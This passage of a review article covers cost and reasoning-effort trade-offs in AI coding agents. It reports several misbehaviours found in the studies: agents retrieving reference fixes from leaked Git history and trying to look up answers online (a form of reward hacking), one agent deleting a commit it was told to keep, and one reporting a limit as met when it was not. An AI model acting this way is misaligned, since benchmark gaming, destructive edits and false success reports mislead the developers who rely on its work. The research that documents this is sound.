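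Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded in 34% of its runs. Restarting at points chosen in the same way raised its estimated success rate by only 5 percentage points. This agent needed more steps, and almost half of its original runs reached the 100-step limit, as did 58% of the continuations. When they gave the agent a full 100 steps from each saved point, the largest drop in success rate came later in all ten of the runs they measured again, so some runs that had looked lost had only run out of steps.

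## Does making the model reason harder pay off?

Users can rarely choose how many steps a run takes, but most providers let them set how much the model reasons before each answer or action. More reasoning gives the model more chances to notice a mistake before acting on it. It also costs more, because providers bill reasoning tokens as output, the most expensive kind of token. In an agent, the setting applies at every step and can change the number of steps.

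### Reasoning in a single answer

The effect is easiest to measure when the model writes one answer and can't run any code. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off on 866 Python tasks, and repeated the comparison five times. The tasks came from HumanEval Pro, MBPP Pro and BugsInPy. The first two build on the short functions used in the repair experiments, and the model must solve the old problem and then a harder one that calls the first solution. BugsInPy contains real bugs from open-source projects. For each bug, the model saw the faulty code and, where available, the failing test, and had one attempt at a fix.

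| Benchmark | Solved, reasoning off | Solved, reasoning on | Runs with a significant gain | Median reasoning tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro (164 tasks) | 71.1% | 76.5% | 2 of 5 | 3,318 |
| MBPP Pro (374 tasks) | 68.1% | 69.5% | 0 of 5 | 2,221 |
| BugsInPy (328 tasks) | 3.5% | 7.9% | 4 of 5 | 3,469 |

Reasoning more than doubled the score on BugsInPy, but only from about 11 bugs to 26. On MBPP Pro, the model wrote over 2,000 reasoning tokens for a typical task, with no statistically significant gain. Models that reasoned longer didn't do better either. Four reasoning models scored between 76.0% and 77.1% on HumanEval Pro, although their median reasoning length ranged from 2,410 to 3,318 tokens.

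The models used the extra text differently depending on the task. Annotators labelled passages from 104 reasoning records. The models checked a proposed answer in 34.3% of the passages when writing new functions, but in only 4.8% when fixing bugs. In 46.1% of the bug-fixing passages, they tried to locate or explain the fault. Better diagnosis may be why reasoning helped on BugsInPy, though the labels can't show this.

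Huang and colleagues also tested how much of the reasoning an answer needs. They stored one reasoning record per task from each of four models, then had Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning off, write answers from both complete and truncated records. With only the first half of each record, accuracy was not significantly lower than with the complete record for any model on any benchmark.

That is weaker evidence of waste than it sounds. On the two function-writing benchmarks, halving the record lowered accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 3.1 points. With Qwen3-32B's own reasoning on HumanEval Pro, accuracy was 76.8% with the full record, 74.2% with the first half, 72.0% with the first quarter and 71.1% with no reasoning. So the first half of the reasoning seems to have provided about half of the gain. The significance tests could easily have missed such a loss, since even the full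 gain from reasoning was significant in only two of five runs. Cutting a stored record also doesn't save the computation used to write it, because the model has already produced the whole text.

### Effort settings in agents

An effort setting doesn't control thinking time as directly as its name suggests, and providers build these settings in different ways. For instance, OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in the prompt, while during training the developers of Kimi K3 penalised runs that exceeded a token budget. With either method, a model may fail at a higher setting on a task it solves at a lower one.

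Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared the reasoning-effort settings of eight models. Most of them work at Together AI, a company that sells access to open-weight models. They tested three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 44 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The settings for the GPT-5.6 models and Sonnet 5 were none, low, medium, high and xhigh (extra high). The open-weight models had different levels, the highest being max. Because of the expense, each agent attempted each task only once per setting.

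On Terminal-Bench, models solved on average about 9 percentage points more tasks at their top setting than at their lowest setting with reasoning, but the gain varied widely. Luna went from 44 tasks to 63, GLM-5.2 solved 64 at both settings, and Kimi K3 dropped from 69 to 65. Every model also failed some tasks at its top setting that it had solved at its lowest. When Sol moved from high to xhigh, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

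These reversals don't show that more reasoning makes a model worse at particular tasks. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task at both settings. With one run at each, it will solve the task at the lower setting and fail at the higher one 16% of the time, and do the opposite just as often. Across 89 such tasks, it would lose about 14 and gain about 14 by chance. In published runs on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each setting, Sun and colleagues found reversals at about the rate chance predicts. Every model still lost some tasks when a task counted as lost only if all four runs failed, but chance produces those losses too, on tasks that an agent seldom solves.

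The effect on cost is much clearer. For tasks that Sol solved at every setting on SWE-bench Pro, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh, or about 4.5 times as much. Input accounted for $0.43 of the increase, because the average run grew from 14.7 model calls to 28.4 and each call reads the context again. The rest came from output, including reasoning. In the same comparison on Terminal-Bench, cost rose by a factor of 2.5 for Sol and 3.0 for Sonnet 5. Tasks solved at every setting are the easiest ones, so these figures measure what a user wastes by choosing a high setting for work that doesn't need it.

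The user's waiting time can cost more than the tokens. Sun and colleagues valued it at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, which raised the cost of those xhigh runs from $1.24 to $4.62. The estimate assumes the user does nothing else while the agent works, so it is closer to an upper limit for someone running several agents.

The results are less certain for the open-weight models than for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Sun and colleagues ran their open-weight models mainly through Together AI. Weinberger and Hozez had planned to vary effort on seven open-weight models through the same company, but dropped the idea because the setting didn't reliably change how much the models computed. The setting did have some effect in Sun and colleagues' tests, since the top setting cost more than the lowest reasoning setting for all eight of their models on tasks solved at every level.

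### Why turning reasoning off can cost more

The none setting removes the reasoning tokens but doesn't always lower the bill. On tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much. Input alone cost $0.0258 per task with reasoning off, compared with $0.0021 at low effort. A model that reasons can plan several actions before making the first one. Without reasoning, the agent seems to work in smaller steps, and each step resends the record of all the earlier ones.

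An agent seems able to do some of its thinking by trying commands and reading the results. On AIME 2026, competition maths problems that the model answers in one go, Terra got 7.3% right with reasoning off and 89.7% at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, where it could run commands, it scored 60.7% with reasoning off and 65.2% at low effort. Sonnet 5 solved 67 of 89 terminal tasks both with reasoning off and at xhigh, and fewer at the settings in between. Inkling did best with reasoning off. Each of these terminal scores comes from a single run per task, so the order of the settings may not hold up, but turning reasoning off clearly hurts an agent much less than a model that must answer at once.

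### More checking at higher effort

Higher effort changes what agents do as well as how long they think. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the actions in a sample of runs, and the largest change between the lowest and highest settings was in checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 solved at both settings, passages about planning a check, running it or confirming the result rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per run. On tasks it failed at both, they rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The added checking did not change the outcome in either group, but the comparison leaves out the tasks where the outcome did change.

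Some of these checks tested the wrong thing, as agents' self-written tests often do. In a task about designing DNA sequences, Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's checker rejected the output for failing that limit. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove secrets from a code repository. Its maximum-effort run did more checking than its lower-effort run, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit (a saved set of changes) that the task required it to keep. The lower-effort run kept the commit and passed.

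### Looking up the reference fix

The SWE-bench Pro results are more seriously distorted because the public containers contain each project's later Git history, including the commit that fixed the issue. An agent can find that commit with ordinary commands and copy the fix. Sol read the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at xhigh.

One task from the codebase of Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows how this adds cost. With reasoning off, Sol fixed the fault from the issue text and the code in 15 calls, for $0.19. At xhigh, it did the same work, then listed the whole Git history and found the reference commit. It overwrote its own file with that commit's version, ran the commit's tests and confirmed that the two files matched byte for byte. Both runs passed, but the second took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

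Sun and colleagues then built a corrected version of the benchmark. They removed the Git history and blocked all network access except to a list of package registries, which are sites that programs download libraries from. Sol still tried to look up answers online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but these attempts failed. The table shows the share of the 44 tasks that each model solved at its lowest setting with reasoning and at its top setting.

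| Model | Original benchmark, lowest → top | Corrected benchmark, lowest → top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
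| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

At the highest effort setting, all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower on the corrected version, and the drop was significant for five of them. The average gain from raising effort shrank from 26 points to 8. About two thirds of the apparent benefit of higher effort on this benchmark therefore seems to have come from looking up answers, which doesn't help in ordinary work, where there is no existing fix to find.

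The size of the remaining benefit is uncertain. With 44 tasks, each task is worth 2.3 points, and every cell in the table comes from a single set of runs. The scoring also counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure, which probably penalised the top settings more. The network block also stopped agents from reading legitimate sources, such as a library's documentation, which they might do more of at higher effort.

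Other researchers have found the same leak. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at maximum effort, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the later history lowered the score of the older Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.5% to 50.6% and that of GPT-5.4 by 3.3 points, while several other models' scores hardly changed. A comparison of effort settings on the original SWE-bench Pro may therefore partly measure how thoroughly each agent searches the history.

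### Effort on harder tasks

Extra reasoning is most likely to help when the agent often fails without it. Weinberger and Hozez tested this on 25 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose reference fixes change at least two files and 40 lines. Both work at PointFive, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, so they have a commercial interest in finding waste. But they chose the tasks by size alone, before seeing any results, and registered the analysis in advance. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 attempted every task in Claude Code at three settings.

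| Model and setting | Tasks solved, of 25 | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 17 | $0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 18 | $1.89 |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 16 | $3.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 12 | $1.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 19 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, xhigh | 17 | $3.00 |

A run at xhigh cost 2.4 times as much as one at low for Sonnet 5 and 4.5 times as much for Opus 5. Opus 5 gained nothing measurable from it. It had solved 16 tasks in an earlier round at low effort, so the difference between 16, 17 and 18 is ordinary variation. When the researchers repeated its low and xhigh runs, no difference between the two reappeared. Extra work can also hurt. Of the two tasks Opus 5 lost at xhigh, it widened the change and broke passing tests in one, and ran out of time without producing a patch in the other. All six timeouts and all four empty patches in the experiment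 came at high or xhigh.

Sonnet 5 did better at high reasoning effort than at low, solving seven more tasks and losing none, a statistically significant difference. But the registered plan's main comparison was between xhigh and low, where Sonnet 5 gained six tasks and lost one, which could be chance. Three of the six gains held up when the researchers repeated the runs. In all three, the low-effort patch had left out a necessary change in another part of the code, an omission that more reasoning might be expected to prevent.

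Low effort had the lowest cost per solved task for both models. But Sonnet 5 solved seven more tasks at high effort, at about $3.30 per additional task, which is cheap compared with a developer's time. Switching to the stronger model cost less than raising the effort. Opus 5 at low effort solved 17 tasks for about $13 in total, while Sonnet 5 at high effort solved 19 for about $44.

The DeepSWE runs give a larger sample of hard tasks. DeepSWE's developers describe the tasks as original, so there are probably fewer ready-made fixes to find. Sun and colleagues used the published runs to estimate how often each model would succeed if allowed one fresh attempt after a failure. The table compares two attempts at low effort with two at xhigh, except for GLM-5.2, where it compares high with max. The last column divides the extra cost per task by the gain in success.

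| Model | Solved, lower setting | Solved, higher setting | Cost per solved task | Cost of each additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 70.6% | $1.04 → $0.60 | $0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 72.0% | $1.75 → $3.30 | $4.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 79.9% | $2.83 → $7.56 | $21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 64.2% | $8.69 → $27.43 | $68 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | 61.5% | $9.07 → $9.98 | $15 |

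The case for high effort is strongest for Luna, which almost never solved these tasks at low effort. The higher setting therefore lowered even its cost per solved task. The larger GPT-5.6 models already solved many tasks at low effort, and each additional solved task cost more. As with extra checking, a higher cost per run is easier to recoup when the success rate starts low. The top setting is not always the best. Sonnet 5 solved 90 DeepSWE tasks at high and 85 at xhigh, counting a task as solved if any of four runs passed. It also did no better at xhigh than at high in Weinberger and Hozez's experiment.

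More reasoning effort can also help when a task has many small requirements and a person has to repair whatever the agent misses. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, had agents build the same web application, a shared board for team meetings, 90 times and tested 14 features by hand. With Claude Opus 4.7, 5 of 18 runs at high effort worked completely on the first try, compared with 16 of 18 at xhigh. Correction requests fell from an average of 0.89 to 0.17 per run, while cost rose 9% to 29%. Most first-try failures were in installing or packaging the application. A common one was a database module that didn't compile inside the container.

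This result comes from one application, and Mehta didn't assign the settings at random. The gain also disappeared when the prompt included an extra paragraph asking for a polished design, with 1 of 6 runs working completely at either setting. The same experiments suggest that extra checks may not be a good substitute for more reasoning. Giving the agent a tool for testing the application in a browser raised the median cost by 42% to 68% without making the application work better, partly because the tool couldn't reach the packaging faults that caused most of the failures.

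The newest models also differ in how much they gain from reasoning harder. On the workplace tasks of *CoworkerBench* (2026), which go beyond coding, raising Claude Opus 5.5 from low to max effort increased its success rate by 26.3 percentage points and its cost per run from $0.33 to $2.55. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 13.5 points from a starting rate of 55.1%, while its cost per run rose from $0.43 to $2.28 and its cost per success from about $0.78 to $3.32. At low effort, Astra used an average of six reasoning tokens per run and succeeded as often as a Gemini 4 model that used over 41,000. No other model's success rate rose significantly. Claude Fable 5.2 gained 8.7 points, which could be chance, while its cost per run rose from $1.05 to $7.54.

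### Tests that are too easy to show a benefit

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two large programming jobs, the core of a business accounting system and a technical drawing program. The model got full marks on both at every level, so the experiment couldn't show that more effort helps. The cost rose, though not steadily, from $1.00 to $4.79 on the first job and from $6.95 to $15.93 on the second.

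The researchers warn against concluding that effort doesn't matter, because Opus 5 already had full marks at its default setting. They had picked the drawing program because the model seemed to fail two of its 31 checks, but both checks turned out to be faulty. The researchers looked for those faults because the failures were identical at all five effort levels.

Extra reasoning effort can be wasted on easy tasks. On eight purpose-built tasks that Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 both solved at low effort, Weinberger and Hozez found that maximum effort raised the cost per success by 1.5 to 2.8 times and lost one task. DeepSeek Harness, a rival to Claude Code, used heavy reasoning for every request by default in the version they tested. Lowering the effort to suit each task cut Sonnet 5's average cost from $0.28 to $0.07 on five small tasks, and all 15 runs still succeeded. The same control saved only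 about 19% in Claude Code, where the default was less wasteful.

### Prompts that ask for more thought or more certainty

Users can also ask for extra reasoning in words. In their main experiment, Weinberger and Hozez added different instructions to otherwise identical requests for 24 short coding tasks. The table shows how the reasoning of six open-weight models changed compared with the plain request. For each instruction, it covers the models for which that instruction looked most wasteful in a first round, which were then tested again on eight new tasks.

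| Added instruction | Reasoning tokens, compared with plain request | What the agent did differently |
|---|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them, implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times | Worked out and dropped about three more approaches |
| Think very deeply and verify each step of the reasoning | 1.6 to 2.2 times | Wrote more text, with no more hypotheses or checks |
| Be absolutely confident and re-verify repeatedly | 1.3 to 1.9 times | Re-checked settled facts, ran more commands after tests passed |
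| The same requirements, restated at length | About 1.0 times | Nothing measurable |

The last row rules out length as the cause. The first three instructions still had an effect when reworded, but its size varied. A short request for several approaches tripled the amount of reasoning, while a wordy one multiplied it by 6.7.

None of this extra reasoning improved the results. Agents asked for several approaches solved 95.2% of their tasks, compared with 96.5% for agents given the plain request. When the results differed on the same task, the plain request did better 26 times and the longer one 13 times. Independent attempts helped in the repair experiments, but here the model compared sketches in its own reasoning and implemented only one, so it had no test results to guide the choice. No discarded approach in the records contained a solution that a plain run had looked for and missed.

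These tasks were too easy to show whether such instructions ever help. With a success rate of 96.5%, the experiment could detect only gains of about three percentage points or more. Asking for several approaches appeared to add 4.8 points on the task-model combinations that seemed hardest, but the gain shrank to 0.4 when the researchers identified the hard cases in one set of runs and measured the effect in another. Almost none of the tasks involved a real design choice, which is where comparing approaches would be most useful.

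Asking for certainty is the instruction most closely tied to self-correction, and it mainly produced redundant checks. In one run, GLM-5.2 noted that all its tests had passed, then set out to verify every requirement again to be "absolutely confident", echoing the prompt. Another agent re-ran a passing test suite six times. Such loops were uncommon, and in 94% of all runs the agent never repeated a passing test without a change in between. But the runs with three or more redundant checks were by far the most expensive. The effect also depended on the model. With Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, asking for certainty multiplied output tokens by about four, the largest effect of any instruction, while asking for deep thought added only 25% to 30%.

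Wrongly telling the agent that the fault was probably in a particular part of the code increased reasoning by a median of 2.6 times, more than most requests for effort did, as the agent tried to reconcile the hint with what it read. Agents also made more claims that they never checked against the code. Such claims were the only labelled habit associated with lower success, though the link was weak. Asking for a definite check, such as one run of the relevant tests after the last edit, avoids both problems, and an instruction that limits the work can reduce the cost further (see "How can agents spend less without losing useful corrections?").

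## How can agents spend less without losing useful corrections?

Ideally, an agent would skip exactly the steps that don't change its result, but nobody can identify those steps while the agent is working. Methods for cutting costs therefore use signals such as a passing test, an unusually long run or a repeated command to decide what to skip. If the signal is poor, the agent also skips checks that would have caught a mistake.

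### Raising effort only after a failure

Low effort is enough for many tasks, so a user could start low and pay for more only when the first attempt fails. Sun and colleagues tested this policy, which they call naïve laddering. The agent attempts the task at its lowest effort setting and, if the result fails a correctness check, tries again at the highest. The user then pays for both attempts.

Suppose an attempt costs c_low at the lowest effort setting and c_high at the highest, and the lowest setting solves a share p of the tasks. The ladder, which retries only the failed tasks at the highest setting, then costs c_low + (1 − p) × c_high per task on average. This is less than c_high whenever p is larger than c_low/c_high. If low effort costs a quarter as much as high effort, the ladder saves money once low effort solves more than a quarter of the tasks. In practice p has to be somewhat higher,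 because the tasks that fail at low effort tend to be harder, and their retries cost more than average.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the ladder solved more tasks than the top setting for all eight models but cost less for only four, three of which are shown in the table.

| Model | Solved, top effort | Solved, ladder | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
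| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

On the corrected SWE-bench Pro, the ladder cost less for seven of the eight models, with a median saving of 15.5%. Its success rates were higher partly because it gets a second attempt after a failure, while the top setting gets only one attempt in total.

The benchmarks' hidden tests checked the first attempt, and Sun and colleagues note that many deployments have nothing comparable. A developer may have a good substitute when a bug comes with a failing test, or when new code must reproduce the output of an old program. Otherwise the check usually comes from the agent's own tests, which are much weaker. In the *FEATUREARC* experiments, about 70% of the stages that failed the hidden tests had ended with a passing self-test, so a ladder that relied on self-tests would not have retried them.

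A model can pick its own effort level from the task description, which avoids the need for a check, but Sun and colleagues found no consistent advantage over choosing at random. A user can also lower the effort on every task. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TokenEconomizer* on 277 SWE-bench tasks with Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Going from high to low effort cut the cost by 31% to 46%, but the agents solved 4 to 10 fewer tasks per hundred.

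### Stopping a run that is going badly

A harness can also end a run early. Cim and colleagues distinguish methods that cap steps or cost, such as the turn limits Gao and Peng studied in 2025, from methods that predict success or failure from the trajectory. At best, a predictor of success could remove the steps after the first correct patch, which make up a median of 35% to 60% of a solved run.

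A single step limit is a crude way to identify failing runs because the normal length of a run varies between projects. Li and colleagues examined 60 runs, ten from each of six projects. The ten failures made up 17% of the runs but 32% of the spending, so stopping failing runs earlier could save money. In Matplotlib, failed runs took 45 turns and successful ones 20, but in Sphinx, a documentation tool, the figures were 36 and 31. A limit that separates failures from successes in Matplotlib would hardly separate them in Sphinx.

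Repeated errors on their own are no better a signal of when to stop. In 45 of the 60 runs, the agent hit the same error message at least twice, and 51% of all spending came after the first repetition. But 36 of the 50 successful runs also contained a repeated error, so stopping at the first repetition would have cut off most of the successful runs before they succeeded.

Microsoft's TokenEconomizer is a controller that runs alongside an unmodified agent. It sets a turn budget for each project from the lengths of earlier successful runs. After each tool call, a fixed rule checks for repeated errors, output full of errors, or a run that has exceeded its budget. The controller calls a language model only if the rule finds one of these. The model reads a short digest of recent actions and judges whether the agent is stuck. The first time the model is confident that it is, the controller sends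 the agent a summary of what it has been doing and asks for a different approach. The controller ends the run only if the pattern returns and the model again finds the agent stuck, or if a much longer run meets a strict rule for stalling.

Used alone in Claude Code, this guard cut the cost by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8. The share of solved tasks rose by 1.5 percentage points with Sonnet and fell by 1.4 with Opus. These savings are small next to the 32% that went to failed runs, probably because the guard has to wait until a run looks bad. It also learned the turn budgets from the benchmark's grades, so a user would need some other record of which earlier runs had succeeded.

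### Why an accurate alarm may not help

If the harness restarts a run it expects to fail, the value of the alarm depends on what the new attempt can achieve. Jain and Vedam work this out exactly. Let p be the chance that a run succeeds if left alone, t the share of failing runs that the monitor flags, f the share of succeeding runs that it flags by mistake, and R the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds with the steps that remain. Restarting every flagged run changes the success rate by

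((1 − p)t + pf) × R − pf.

Suppose half of an agent's runs would succeed if left alone, and a monitor that is right 90% of the time restarts 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the good ones. The success rate then changes by 0.5R − 0.05, where R is the success rate of fresh attempts. The first term is the success gained from restarts, and the second is the success lost by interrupting good runs. If fresh attempts never succeed, the restarts lower the success rate by 5 points, and if they succeed 80% of the time, they raise it by 35. Jain and Vedam give the same range for a monitor of this accuracy.

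Restarting therefore raises the success rate only when R is larger than the share of alarms that are false, here 10%. That threshold is low for tasks the agent sometimes solves. But many failed runs come from tasks the agent almost never solves, where R is close to zero and restarting hardly raises the success rate even after a correct alarm. On those tasks it is better to stop without restarting, which saves money but leaves the task unsolved.

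Jain and Vedam also asked whether recorded runs could justify the choice between continuing and restarting on a particular task. They compared the two options at six points in 130 runs, and none of the 103 resulting comparisons met their standard of certainty. This is unsurprising with about five runs per task, because an agent that fails all five could still have a true success rate of up to 52%, by the usual 95% interval. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), which Cim and colleagues cite, also questions early failure prediction.

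These doubts don't rule out better systems. Jain and Vedam cite FailFast-RestartSmart, whose developers report lower costs and more solved tasks. Its monitor is trained on recorded runs, and when the agent starts a new attempt, it can inspect or reuse the old edits.

### Removing repeated work

Some work looks wasteful because it repeats what the agent has already done, so identifying it requires no prediction. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for three kinds of repetition in 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the average share of a task's cost that each kind took up.

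| Repeated work | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading code already retrieved | 5.0% | 8.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% |
| Writing a near-copy of an earlier script | 1.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Rerunning the same tests on unchanged code | 0.8% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| All three | 6.9% | 21.2% | 22.1% | 22.8% |

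Rerunning tests on unchanged code is the clearest and least expensive form of redundant checking. Verification takes up about half or more of the steps after the first correct patch, so most late checks are probably new tests rather than exact repeats. Agents that skipped only the repeats would still run those new tests and catch any mistakes they reveal.

Even repeated checks often have a cause that a harness could fix. On one Django task, Claude Code ran the same tests eight times without changing its patch and got the same module error each time, because it was running them incorrectly. In mini-SWE-agent, the model often edits files with shell commands that can fail without an error message, so it rereads the code around its edit to check the change. Claude Code's editing tool returns the updated code, and Claude Code did 56 such rereadings, compared with 274 to 374 in each mini-SWE-agent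 setting. A tool that shows the result of an edit makes this check unnecessary, which is safer than telling the agent to check less.

Hu and colleagues then tested three remedies on 300 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, in over 10,000 runs. The first was CodeGraph, a tool that lets the agent look up whole functions and the links between them instead of searching text. It didn't reliably reduce rereading, partly because its output was long, and it raised the cost by up to 28.14%. The second was guidance that a model wrote from the agent's recorded runs. It cut the cost by at most 22.32% and tended to be too specific to the runs it came from.

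The third remedy, a short set of general rules, worked best and cut costs by 7.88% to 41.73%. The largest saving is almost twice the largest share of cost that Hu and colleagues had traced to repetition. Part of the difference arises because skipping a step also shortens the context for every later step. But the rules probably also discouraged work outside the three categories, and some of that work could have been useful checking, although Hu and colleagues aimed to preserve task performance when they wrote the rules.

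Most of TokenEconomizer's savings likewise have little to do with correction. The harness that Li and colleagues profiled sent descriptions of 23 tools to the model at every turn, though no project used more than seven. Removing tools that seemed irrelevant cut the cost by 13.2% with Sonnet 5 and 17.7% with Opus 4.8. TokenEconomizer also collects one-line facts about each project, such as how to run its tests, and keeps only those that later runs confirm. Adding these facts to the prompt saved 11.8% and 14.3%, respectively.

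With all three parts active, TokenEconomizer lowered the average cost by 18.4% to 30.9% across five combinations of agent and model. The share of solved tasks rose in four of them and fell by one point in the fifth, Claude Code with Opus 4.8. In that combination, low effort also saved about 31%, but the share of solved tasks fell by 3.6 points. Because TokenEconomizer needs some experience first, it initially cost more than the unmodified agent in five of the six projects, but by the sixth task it was cheaper in all six.

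### Checking an edit against a plan

An agent may also need fewer checks if it knows beforehand what a finished edit should look like. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in Claude Code. The system draws a graph of one function, showing either the order in which its blocks of code can run or how values pass through it. The agent marks the suspected fault on the graph and writes down the change it intends, such as a new condition before a certain block. After the edit, FlowPlan redraws the graph and compares the actual change with the plan. A final check lists any changed functions that the plan didn't mention.

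Agents have a lot of room to save tokens. When Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on SWE-bench Pro without FlowPlan, it used about two thirds of its tokens after its first substantial edit. On one Ansible task, it found the right file at its second model call, made 27 more calls before editing, then made another 21 to test and check. It solved the task in 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens, compared with 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens with FlowPlan.

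| Benchmark | Fewer tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fewer tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (158 tasks) | 53–54% | 24–28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (218 tasks) | 65–68% | 26–27% |
| SecBench, security fixes in C and C++ (169 tasks) | 26–32% | 6–8% |

FlowPlan's token savings were significant in five of the six settings, and the share of solved tasks didn't change significantly in any. But tests on samples of this size could miss a loss of a few percentage points. The saving in money may also differ from the saving in tokens, because 98% of the baseline's tokens in the Haiku runs on SWE-bench Pro were cheap cache reads.

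A matching graph shows that the agent made the change it planned, but not that the change resolves the issue. If the agent has misread the issue, its plan and edit will match and both will be wrong, just as a test it writes can contain the same mistake as its code. Sepidband and colleagues say the two main remaining difficulties are finding the exact location of the fault and planning the whole repair. The agent can still choose to run tests, which limits the harm from a bad plan.

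### Training on failed attempts

Training can also change how a model uses the record of a failure. Reinforcement learning for coding agents usually treats attempts as independent. The model makes several attempts at each issue, tests score each patch 1 or 0, and training makes the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely. In this setup, the model never practises continuing from its own failed patch.

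*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to correct its failed patches. The model starts with eight attempts per issue. After each failure, the system restores the original code, shows the model its failed patch and the test output, and lets it try once more. Each attempt keeps its own score, so a failure followed by a success counts as 0 and 1. A variant gave both attempts the final score, which rewarded failed patches when the second attempt succeeded. The model trained this way recovered from 17.7% of its failures, compared with 20.4% for the standard version, though this comparison rests on one set of runs.

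The researchers trained the small Qwen3.5-4B on 4,518 tasks and tested it on all of SWE-bench Verified. The middle columns show how often a second attempt succeeded after the first failed, when the model either started from scratch or had the failed patch and test output in its prompt.

| Version of the model | Solved at first attempt | Second attempt, from scratch | Second attempt, with failure shown | Tokens per task to solve 50% | Tokens per task to solve 60% |
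|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 8.22 million | 13.57 million |
| Usual training | 38.9% | 18.6% | 15.7% | 4.39 million | 6.29 million |
| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 17.0% | 19.0% | 3.15 million | 5.08 million |

Without the new training, the model did worse when it saw its failure than when it started afresh, which matches Verma's results with small models on short programs. FC-SWE did better when it saw its failure, by a modest two percentage points, which suggests that the penalty depends partly on training. This improvement required the test output. When the prompt included only the failed patch, FC-SWE's second attempts succeeded 15.7% of the time, less often than fresh attempts.

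The usual training alone achieves about three quarters of the fall from 8.22 to 3.15 million tokens. The remaining gap between it and FC-SWE at 50% is probably exaggerated, because tokens are counted over whole attempts. FC-SWE passed 50% with two attempts, while the usual training reached 48.5% with two and needed a third. At 60%, FC-SWE used 19% fewer tokens than the usual training.

All of these token counts assume that the benchmark's own tests judge each attempt, supply the feedback and stop the agent at the first success. Liufu and colleagues leave to future work how agents recover with the checks available in ordinary use. They also leave out the cost of training, and they used 100 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks to choose which version of the model to report. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) describes the more direct approach of training coding agents to avoid unproductive turns.

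### Savings that backfire

Shortening the long test logs and search results in an agent's context can raise the bill instead of lowering it. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) reports the experiment that Agarwal and colleagues cite, in which a 38.4% cut in tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8%. The paper's main comparison covers 2,908 Claude Code runs on 103 tasks.

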